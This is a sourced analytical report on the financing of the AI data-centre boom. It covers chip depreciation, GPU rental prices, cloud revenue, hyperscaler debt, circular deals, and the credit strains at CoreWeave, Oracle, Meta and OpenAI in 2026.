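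Gartner also warned that if spending continues as planned, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that owners might have to reduce the value of the assets in their accounts. This is the amount at risk, not a forecast of losses. Gartner thinks owners could still reach a 12% return, at the end of 2032 at the earliest (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*).

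The Gartner and Bain estimates indicate that data centre owners will need revenue in the trillions of dollars a year by about 2031, and that today's products may not provide it. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, concludes from them that much of the investment will never make a return, but neither forecast rules out a later return. Bain's gap consists largely of revenue from products that don't exist yet, and Gartner's forecast ends when the most expensive data centres will have barely opened.

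### How long do AI chips keep their value?

In the formula, a chip's useful life is the number of years in which it earns more than it costs to run. Companies can only guess at this number in their accounts, and they have changed their guesses several times. Dubach reports that hyperscalers raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to five and then six. Amazon then took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, and in January 2025 it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster.

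Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks even five years is too long to depreciate the equipment over. In late 2025 he estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, inflating their reported profits by more than 20%.

The $475 billion of equipment in the four companies' 2026 plans would cost $79 billion a year if they spread it over six years, or $158 billion a year over three. If the three-year life is right, using six would understate the costs of that one year's purchases by about $200 billion by the end of 2028. Spending has grown so much since Burry made his estimate that, if he is right about how long chips last, the estimate is now too low.

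Changing the assumed life of the chips doesn't change the company's cash, since it has already paid for them. But investors may mistake the reported profit for money the company can keep, when it will soon have to spend it on replacements. Lenders can make the same mistake. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loans to the neocloud CoreWeave assume its chips lose value evenly over six years.

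### What rental prices say about old chips

The best test of a chip's value is what people will pay to use it. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and has since replaced that generation with its Blackwell chips, including the B200. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, about when Burry made his charge, and then rose.

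| Date | Chip | Price per hour | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Market index |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Market index |
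| Late November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Price implied by market data |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). They differ by 79 cents, which is a reason not to compare different measures too closely. The market index is from Tunguz (2026), whose figures imply that rent for the H200, an improved H100, also rose from $2.03 to $3.15 in the same six weeks. Rents for older chips were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

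Suppose an H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, and customers rent it 85% of the time. With a 10% return and running costs at 40% of revenue, the formula gives a break-even rent of $2.69 an hour if the chip lasts five years and $3.88 if it lasts three. An owner who received October 2026's transaction price throughout would just break even over five years. At the price a year earlier, the owner would have fallen far short. These figures leave out the cost of the building.

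Resale prices support the same conclusion. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value, and that the A100, a chip from 2020, has kept most of its value. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, an executive at a neocloud says the company still rents out chips it has fully written off, and calls the people who expected it to throw them away "completely wrong". The executive has an interest in saying so, but customers are paying for old chips.

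This is strong evidence against Burry's claim that chips become nearly worthless after two or three years, but much weaker evidence that chips bought in 2026 will last six years. Old chips are valuable because customers can't get enough new ones. If the supply of new chips caught up with demand, rents could fall below break-even, as they did in 2025.

A shortage of electricity can also shorten a chip's useful life. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, argued that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, it would make no sense to run H100s in a data centre with limited power. It added that the H100s would have few buyers, because the companies able to house used chips are largely the same ones that want to sell them.

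This prediction about prices has been wrong so far, but the mechanism is real. A full data centre might have enough power for 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s. At the latest prices in the table, and with the chips rented 85% of the time, the H100s would bring in about $20 million a year and the B200s about $50 million. If the B200s cost $60,000 each to install, or $42 million in total, the extra $30 million a year would repay that in about a year and a half. The owner would therefore have good reason to replace H100s that were still earning money. While new chips are scarce, however, owners are more likely to put them in new buildings and keep the old chips running.

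### From training to cheaper work

Owners keep chips in use for a long time by moving them to less demanding jobs. A lab trains its largest models on tens of thousands of the newest chips working together, and it soon wants a bigger and faster cluster. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* reports that some industry experts think no one will ever train a leading model in the same data centre twice.

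Inference is easier to spread out, because a small group of chips can answer one user's question without the rest of the data centre. SiliconANGLE wrote in November 2025 that chips usually spend their third and fourth years serving users, then move to routine work such as processing a company's own documents or adapting small models to a particular task.

Open-weight models increase demand for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones. The cheapest open model of similar ability could finish a task for about a fifth of the closed model's cost. Customers with simple, high-volume work can therefore rent old chips and run a free model on them. This supports rents for old chips, but it also takes business from the labs whose payments are supposed to support rents for new ones.

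The amount of low-priced work will have to grow very quickly. If the four companies spent 65% of their budgets on equipment in both 2024 and 2026, they bought nearly three times as much equipment in 2026. Those chips will start moving to low-priced work around 2029 and 2030. The H100s made that move when compute was scarce, and nobody knows whether it will also be scarce when the much larger 2026 generation does the same.

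A chip's value depends on this later work, so a strong first contract is weak evidence of that value. CoreWeave's largest customer, Microsoft, provided 67% of its revenue in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors argue that the important price is the one a customer pays when such a contract ends and the owner has to rent the same machines out again. Few of the big contracts signed during the boom have reached that point.

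### How much revenue is there now?

Cloud computing sales are growing unusually fast for such large businesses. The third-quarter figures in the table come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on five technology companies' results. The last column multiplies each business's increase in quarterly revenue from a year earlier by four, to show how much yearly revenue it has added.

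| Business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | Yearly revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0bn | 39% | $52bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | $43bn |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $62bn |
| Total | $109.9bn | 56% | $157bn |

This is enough to repay what the three companies spent in 2025, about $287 billion. That total excludes Meta, which spent about $72 billion and doesn't have a comparable cloud business. Under the formula, repaying the $287 billion takes $118 billion of yearly revenue, or $160 billion if equipment lasts only three years. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because some of the growth came from ordinary cloud services. Google's figure also includes sales of its own chip systems, which bring in revenue once and cost a lot to make.

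The test gets harder in 2027 because the same three companies plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, which would require another $243 billion of yearly revenue. To keep up, they would have to increase the amount of revenue they add each year by more than half, and they plan to spend even more in 2027.

Meta's return is harder to measure, because it uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective. Its revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $53 billion at an annual rate. The formula requires only about $30 billion for its 2025 spending. But nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the growth came from AI, and its operating profit rose by only 11%, even excluding a large legal charge.

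A narrower measure covers only revenue from AI computing. Blockworks reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that the industry outside China took in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. Azhar said this "just about clears the depreciation hurdle", but it isn't enough to also cover running costs and a return for investors. If running costs took 40% of revenue, only $15 billion would be left to cover the $21 billion of depreciation.

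That $25 billion is equivalent to $100 billion a year. Under the formula, the spending Gartner expects through 2030 would require about $3 trillion a year in revenue by 2031, so revenue from AI computing would have to double roughly every year for five years. Google Cloud doubled in the year to September 2026, but AWS and Azure grew far more slowly, and doubling gets harder as a business grows.

### Whose money is in the backlog?

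Cloud companies answer doubts about future demand by pointing to their contract backlogs. But Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its backlog, which was then $625 billion. By the end of September 2026, the backlog had reached $677 billion, up about $285 billion (73%) from a year earlier. OpenAI's promise in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services could explain nearly all of that year's increase.

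A cloud company's backlog shows that a lab has agreed to pay, but the lab may still have to earn most of the money from customers who haven't signed contracts. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have promised to pay Anthropic.

Adding up AI companies' revenues overstates demand. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that reviews contracts. The software company pays Anthropic $50 to use its model, and Anthropic spends 58% of that, or $29, on renting chips from Amazon. The three sellers report $179 of revenue between them, although the law firm paid only $100. Only $29 of the law firm's $100 can go towards repaying the data centre, which is close to Gartner's limit of 30%.

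An estimate has to use either what final customers pay or what data-centre owners receive, because adding the two would count some money twice. The second figure can mislead because some of what owners receive comes from investors. OpenAI's compute bill exceeded its revenue by $4 billion in 2025, so investors must have supplied at least that much. The cloud companies recorded that $4 billion as ordinary revenue, but it would disappear if investors stopped supplying it, even if OpenAI kept all its customers.

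## Where does the money come from, and what limits the supply?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still pay for most of their data centres with cash from their own businesses, but in the third quarter of 2026 that cash no longer covered the full cost. According to 王, free cash flow was negative at three of the four.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | What affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | Heavy spending on data centres |
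| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | Included a $5.2bn European Union fine and a build-up of chip stocks |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | Was +$10.6bn a year earlier |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | Late deliveries kept spending about $5bn below plan |
| Total | −$26.1bn | |

The four spent over $210 billion in the quarter, so their operations paid for roughly seven-eighths of it. Microsoft's surplus doesn't help the others, though, so Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had to find almost $45 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders. Meta could easily cover its share, since Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that it had over $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to do so every quarter for almost ten years.

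The gaps will probably last for some time. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at each of the six largest hyperscalers, which include Oracle and SpaceX. It forecasts no recovery until 2029.

That date depends on the assumption that revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow in 2028. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) explains that the six companies don't tell S&P what their AI investments earn, so its analysts assume the investments will pay off. The forecast helps estimate how much money the companies will need until then, but it isn't independent evidence that the spending will pay for itself.

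### Who supplies the money, and who loses it?

A company that can't pay for a data centre from its own cash can raise the money in several ways, which differ mainly in who loses money if the data centre earns too little.

| Source | Who supplies the money | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | The company's existing businesses | Its shareholders |
| Investment-grade bonds | Insurers, pension funds and bond funds | Shareholders, and bondholders only if the whole company can't pay |
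| Bank loans | Banks | The borrower's shareholders, then the bank |
| Private credit | Funds that lend money for insurers, pension funds and others | The borrower's shareholders, then the fund's investors |
| A separate company that owns the data centre | Outside investors and lenders, often with a small stake from the tenant | That company's shareholders, then its lenders, unless the tenant gave a guarantee |
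| Loans secured on chips | Banks and private credit funds | The chip owner's shareholders, then the lender if the chips sell for less than the debt |
| Supplier finance | Chipmakers and cloud companies | The supplier, which also loses a customer |
| New shares | Stock-market and private investors | New and existing shareholders |
| Sovereign funds | Governments with savings to invest | The fund, usually as a shareholder |

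Technology companies used to borrow much less than other firms. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, describe how this changed. They argue that AI investment has become too large to fund from operating cash alone, and that selling new shares is a poor substitute because AI share prices are volatile and each sale dilutes existing owners. Debt lets a company spread the cost over the years in which a data centre earns money.

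Bonds are the largest outside source of money. Investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, are claims on the whole company, so Alphabet would still pay its bondholders from search advertising revenue if one of its data centres stood empty. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) put hyperscalers' bond sales at over $100 billion in 2025. By S&P's count, sales rose from $70 billion in all of 2025 to $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). The two totals for 2025 differ, evidently because they cover different things.

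Private credit funds negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until they mature. Their investors typically can't withdraw money for four to eight years, so withdrawals don't force the funds to sell loans quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8% of their outstanding loans, and estimated that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. That estimate now looks low, because it was based on AI investment growing by 50–300% in five years, and the four largest spenders roughly doubled their budgets in 2026 alone.

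These lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues thought this was hard to reconcile with AI companies' very high share prices. They argued that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

A third possibility is that neither lenders nor shareholders are wrong. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of defaulting, but success would double the value of one and multiply the value of the other by twenty. A lender gets the same repayment from both, so it should charge both the same interest, while shareholders should pay far more for the second company. The similar interest rates are therefore only weak evidence that somebody has made a mistake.

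### Data centres that belong to someone else

A hyperscaler can also use a data centre without buying it. BIS describes the usual arrangement:

1. Investors set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to build and own the data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The vehicle borrows most of the money from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions.
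3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the capacity.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders.

Meta, for example, is funding only a fifth of the cost of its sites in Texas and Louisiana, so other investors and lenders have to supply almost $33 billion. Most of the debt in such deals stays out of the hyperscaler's accounts, although the hyperscaler's rent pays for it. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

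The hyperscaler may add a residual value guarantee, a promise that the building will be worth at least a certain amount when the lease ends. Suppose a company leases a data centre for four years, with the option to renew, and guarantees that the building will be worth $20 billion at the end of that term. If the company leaves and the building is worth only $12 billion, the company has to pay the other $8 billion. The guarantee makes lenders willing to finance a building whose only tenant may leave, but it also returns much of the risk to the tenant, which would have to pay when it probably already has too many data centres.

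Such promises are easy to miss in company accounts. Under American accounting rules, a tenant counts the rent for an optional renewal only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and a payment under the guarantee only if it will probably have to make one. A company could decide that it meets neither test and count neither amount, although it will have to renew or pay unless the building holds its value. Moody's (2026), another rating agency, warned in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that these figures depend on "significant judgment about the future". Jones (2026) reports in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* that S&P also thinks the companies probably have more AI-related liabilities than are currently known, though its lead analyst saw no need to change their ratings.

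Neoclouds have no large existing business to borrow against, so they often offer their chips as security. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan that it repays evenly over five years. After two years it still owes $48 million. If its main customer then leaves, the lender can recover the full debt as long as the chips would sell for $60 million. But if a glut has cut their price to $30 million, the lender loses $18 million and the neocloud's owners lose everything they put in. Rents for old chips rose in 2026, so lenders had not yet faced an industry-wide fall in chip prices.

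Selling shares is the safest way for a company to raise money, because it never has to repay it. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to Phillips. Labs depend on selling shares much more than hyperscalers do, and they sell some of them to sovereign funds. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. A sovereign fund can wait decades for a return, but its government may want data centres at home or need the money when oil prices fall.

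### How a circular deal works

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent for a deal of this kind, in which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems in data centres.

A simpler deal with invented numbers shows what each side gets:

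1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab.
2. The lab uses the $10 billion to buy chips from the chipmaker.
3. The chipmaker spends $3 billion on making the chips and delivers them.
4. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit.

The chipmaker has its $10 billion back, but it has $3 billion less cash than before because it paid to make the chips. In effect, it has swapped those chips for shares in the lab, which has taken on no new debt. No customer outside the deal has paid anything yet.

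If the lab uses the chips to earn a lot from customers, the shares may be worth more than $10 billion. If the lab fails, the shares are worthless, and the chipmaker loses the $3 billion it spent making the chips. If it could have sold the chips to someone else, as it probably could have during a shortage, it loses the full $10 billion.

There is a good case for such deals. A lab that borrowed the $10 billion might default if it grew more slowly than it hoped, but shares don't require fixed payments. The chipmaker shares the risk and probably understands the technology better than a bank does. The lab also secures scarce chips, and the chipmaker gains a customer whose future orders help it decide how much manufacturing capacity to reserve. Carmakers have lent money to their customers for a century for similar reasons.

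But car buyers repay their loans from wages, which mostly come from outside the car industry. An AI lab can repay its supplier only from AI sales or from money that other investors put into AI. Supplier financing makes demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker sold $100 billion of chips last year and sells $110 billion this year, it reports growth of 10%. If its own investments paid for $10 billion of this year's sales and none of last year's, sales to customers with their own money didn't grow at all. Investors who value the chipmaker on its growth could be badly misled, even though its investments paid for less than 10% of this year's sales.

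Circular deals also make several companies likely to fail together. Suppose a cloud company borrows to buy chips for an AI lab, and the chipmaker guarantees the loan. The lender relies on both the lab's contract with the cloud company and the chipmaker's guarantee. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt the lab and the chipmaker at once, so the guarantee would lose value just when the lender needed it.

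In its June 2026 annual report, the BIS also saw a risk of borrowers pledging the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). Quartz adds that companies often disclose little about the terms of these deals. If a company used $50 million of chips as security for two $40 million loans, each lender would think its loan was safe, but together they could recover at most $50 million of their $80 million from the chips.

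The best way to judge a circular deal is by whether outside customers will eventually pay enough to cover it. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 more than covered its compute bill, so its suppliers' investments mostly paid for faster growth. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 fell short of its compute bill, so it needed investors' money to pay for the computing it was already using. The same deal is much riskier with a lab in OpenAI's position.

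### What the Bank of England's $4 trillion includes

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of the bonds that investment-grade companies sell worldwide. If chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

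The $305 billion is much more than the four largest spenders' combined cash gap, which was about $26 billion in the third quarter. Oracle and SpaceX account for some of the difference. Companies also sell bonds to repay old ones, buy back shares and build up cash for the following year, so bond sales are a poor measure of how far spending exceeds income.

The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' total potential exposure was slightly above $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes, this includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (promises to lend or pay if another source of money fails). The estimate covers the same six companies as S&P's forecast, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026).

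The figure is neither a debt nor a forecast of losses. A company must repay a bond whatever happens, but it may never have to pay anything on a guarantee, and when it pays for chips under a purchase commitment, it receives the chips. Alphabet's purchase commitments and other future obligations make up about a quarter of the total, if the Bank counted all of them.

The $4 trillion matters more as a measure of how hard it would be for companies to cut their spending. Nangle reports that S&P expects the same six companies to spend more than $7 trillion in the five years to 2030. The $4 trillion includes commitments to some of that spending. A company that wanted to halve its budget after a bad year would already have signed contracts for much of it.

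The total also leaves out Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments and the debt of neoclouds, because it covers only the six companies. But adding Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers' would count some data centres twice, since Amazon may have promised to buy the chips that Anthropic has promised to rent.

### How much can one borrower borrow?

The international Basel standard limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with $200 billion of such capital could therefore lend a single company at most $50 billion, and most banks set themselves much lower limits.

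The rule is harder to apply when many borrowers depend on one lab. Suppose a bank lends $6 billion to each of ten data-centre companies, all of which rent to OpenAI. Each loan is well below the limit, but together they exceed it. Under the Basel standard, banks must treat borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. For these ten, that depends on whether the bank thinks they could find other tenants.

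Banks that reach their limits can sell loans to private credit funds and insurers, so the limits move much of the risk elsewhere but don't necessarily reduce the total. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, described a stress test which found that the investors who would take the first losses were mostly outside the regulated banking system. Banks still bear some of the risk because they lend to the vehicles that own data centres.

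Bond investors also avoid putting too much money into one company. An American mutual fund that calls itself diversified can't put more than 5% of its assets into a single company's securities, though a quarter of its portfolio is exempt from this limit. Many investors have stricter rules. These limits could soon restrict how much hyperscalers can borrow if their borrowing keeps growing at its current pace. If the six hyperscalers' bond sales doubled again in 2027 and other companies' sales stayed the same, the six would account for about 15% of that year's investment-grade bonds. Another doubling in 2028 would raise their share to about 26%.

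Investors may stop buying long before they reach a formal limit. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists complained that AI companies would be selling bonds for years and were giving investors little warning of new sales. A fund that buys Amazon's bonds today doesn't know how many more Amazon will sell next month, and a large new sale usually lowers the price of the old bonds. The fund therefore has good reason to hold back some money or demand more interest.

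Credit ratings also limit how much companies can borrow. S&P compares a company's debt and similar commitments with its EBITDA, which is its yearly profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Nangle reports that Microsoft could lose its top rating if these obligations exceeded its yearly EBITDA. Oracle's can reach 4.5 times its yearly EBITDA before S&P considers cutting its much lower rating. S&P doesn't apply these thresholds mechanically, but under Oracle's, a $1 billion shortfall in yearly EBITDA would reduce the amount it can owe by $4.5 billion.

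A downgrade would do more harm to Oracle than to Amazon. Amazon was on course to pass its downgrade threshold by 2027 unless its earnings rose or its spending slowed, but it would still have a strong rating after a downgrade. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July 2026 to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Another cut would force investors who are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt to sell Oracle's bonds, about $117 billion of which count towards major bond indexes.

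EBITDA is a generous measure for companies that buy AI chips, because it leaves out depreciation. If a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, the chips lose $20 billion of value a year, but this doesn't reduce the company's EBITDA. A company can therefore appear able to borrow more even as it needs more of its income to replace old chips.

### Competition for the world's savings

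AI companies have to compete with governments for lenders' money. The Bank of England reported that in several advanced economies, government bond yields, the returns investors get for lending to governments, were near their highest in almost two decades. An insurer that can earn a good return from a government has little reason to take the risk of lending to a data centre unless the data centre pays considerably more.

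Higher interest rates hardly limit the strongest companies. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of bonds would cost all the hyperscalers together about $3 billion a year, while Alphabet alone made a profit of $26 billion in one quarter.

For a neocloud or data-centre vehicle, the same increase can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a project costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year after running costs and depreciation. The owner borrows $80 million at 10% and pays $8 million a year in interest, which leaves $2 million, a 10% return on the $20 million the owner put in. At 11% interest, the owner's return falls to 6%, less than the 11% the lender earns for taking less risk. At 12.5%, interest takes all $10 million and the owner earns nothing.

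AI borrowing may be one reason interest rates are high. Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (2026) describes experts debating this as insurers and pension funds buy more debt from technology companies. If a pension fund sells US government bonds to buy Amazon's, the government has to find another lender and may have to pay more interest. The Bank of England said only that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. It attributed the rise in British yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher official interest rates. The effect of AI is probably still small, since the US government's deficit in its 2025 financial year was about $1.8 trillion, roughly six times the hyperscalers' expected bond sales in 2026.

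The final limit is how much the world saves. World saving has to match world investment, which is roughly a quarter of output, or about $32 trillion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI investment at $1.02 trillion, about 3% of that. Much of the $32 trillion replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If replacements take half, AI's share of the money left for new investment is about 6%.

The world has enough savings to pay for the build-out for several more years, if savers are willing to lend them. To attract a larger share of those savings, AI companies would have to offer better returns than houses, factories and government bonds. Alphabet could afford to pay investors much more than it does now, but a neocloud whose profit barely exceeds its interest bill could not. Such a company may run out of money while savings are still plentiful.

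## Did investors begin to pull back in 2026?

Investors pulled back from some AI companies in the autumn of 2026, but not from others. In November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. At the start of December, OpenAI was still looking for the last $9 billion of a funding round it had cut from $30 billion to $20 billion.

### The drop in borrowing after June

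Lenders were eager to fund AI data centres in June 2026. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% interest to pay for a site that CoreWeave would rent. The rate had been 10% the previous November. Lenders' earlier worry about AI borrowers had therefore faded in about half a year.

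AI companies worldwide sold $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September, an 80% fall. The figures come from a Morgan Stanley report, which the *Financial Times* publicised and 高 summarised in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. AI companies sold no bonds in the American investment-grade market in September.

The comparison exaggerates the change, because it sets the busiest month of the year against the second-quietest. AI companies sold $466 billion of debt in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $216 billion they sold in all of 2025. They averaged about $52 billion a month. In June, Morgan Stanley had forecast a little over $570 billion for the whole year, according to California Telegraph's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Companies had borrowed about 82% of that amount by the end of September, three-quarters of the way through the year.

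Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause. Its analysts thought companies had done much of their borrowing early, permits and politics were delaying new data centres, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their loans. They didn't think investors were short of money. Morgan Stanley has a reason to be optimistic, because it earns fees from arranging bond sales, but its point about early borrowing is consistent with the numbers. Amazon also borrowed £4.25 billion in the British market in September, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank sold about $10 billion of riskier bonds.

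Borrowing probably recovered after September, but nobody has a consistent measure of how much. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives that estimate in late November, along with a Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion by October. Subtracting Morgan Stanley's $466 billion for the nine months through September from either figure wouldn't measure the recovery, because each covers different kinds of debt. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion for the same nine months.

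### Why CoreWeave's debt costs both 7% and 15%

In June, CoreWeave sold bonds yielding 9.675% that weren't secured on any particular chips or contracts, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On October 14, their yield passed 15% and CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%, as Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. By November 6, the yield was above 16%.

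A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at today's price. CoreWeave still pays 9.625% interest on these bonds, which fall due in July 2032. At a yield of 15%, they would sell for about 80 cents on the dollar. The existing bondholders would bear that loss, and CoreWeave would pay the higher rate only when it needed to sell new bonds or replace old ones. Interest at 15% could use up everything a new data centre earns.

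Most of CoreWeave's debt has a much lower interest rate. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts 96% of it at 7%, because customers with top credit ratings have signed contracts for the capacity. If CoreWeave gets into trouble, lenders with a claim on these contracts can still collect what the customers owe, while ordinary bondholders get only what is left after those lenders are repaid. The 96% figure is probably too high, since CoreWeave sold $4.6 billion of bonds at 9% or more in 2025 alone. Those bonds equal about 9% of the roughly $50 billion it owed by mid-October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

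Part of the gap between 7% and 15% comes from comparing different dates, because CoreWeave agreed to much of its cheap debt before the autumn. In June, its plain bonds yielded less than three points more than the Applied Digital bonds. But Rike and Buchanan estimated that in early November a data centre with strong tenants could still borrow at 7–9%, so the gap had grown to at least six points. Lenders evidently still trusted CoreWeave's best customers to pay, but were much less sure that it could find equally good customers for the data centres it had yet to fill.

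That doubt comes from a mismatch in the lengths of CoreWeave's contracts. The company leases data centres for fifteen years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter periods, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. When a customer's contract ends, CoreWeave still owes rent on the building.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to about 12% a year in mid-October, so a lender would have paid $1.2 million a year to protect $10 million of bonds. Traders usually assume that bondholders recover about 40% of their money after a default. On that assumption, the price implies a roughly one in five chance of default each year, or over 60% within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because the price also includes a reward for taking on the risk. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told his staff that markets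 sometimes misunderstand a new type of company and act irrationally.

### Trouble at Oracle and a warning for Meta

In September, banks including Santander and Jefferies were trying to sell investors a loan of about $18 billion for Oracle's New Mexico data centre. Traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI債務市場急凍*. Investors worried about construction delays, uncertain power supplies and Oracle's growing debts. If the banks had sold the whole loan at 90 cents on the dollar, they would have lost about $1.8 billion.

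Loans that banks can't sell also leave them less room to make new ones. In late October, the head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank had nearly reached its limit for lending to the sector (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*).

Meta is a far stronger borrower than Oracle or CoreWeave. But on October 30, S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing the company's negative cash flow and uncertainty about its spending plans. S&P did not lower the rating itself, but a negative outlook means it may do so over the next couple of years.

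At about the same time, Meta announced that it planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was only slightly negative, so it must have been preparing for much heavier spending or for a time when money would be harder to raise. A special committee at the company gave the second reason, saying Meta should raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Companies order chips early for the same reason, to get them before others do. If every company raises money early because it expects the others to, they can cause the shortage they fear.

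*AI Credit Crunch?* (Yardeni, 2026) collects similar warnings that three chief executives gave in October. Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom said capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Larry Fink of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said competition for capital was the fiercest he had seen in his career. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" but that capital was scarce.

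All three know the market well, but they also have interests in it. Tan and Huang sell chips and want their customers to get financing. In August, Nvidia announced plans with BlackRock and five other firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. Fink's remark also describes many companies looking for money, which can happen even while investors are supplying more than ever.

### OpenAI's funding round

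In September 2026, OpenAI began asking investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* gives the original valuation as $1.5 trillion.

The round started badly. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, almost $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Investors also complained that they couldn't see enough of its accounts and that it was using up cash too quickly.

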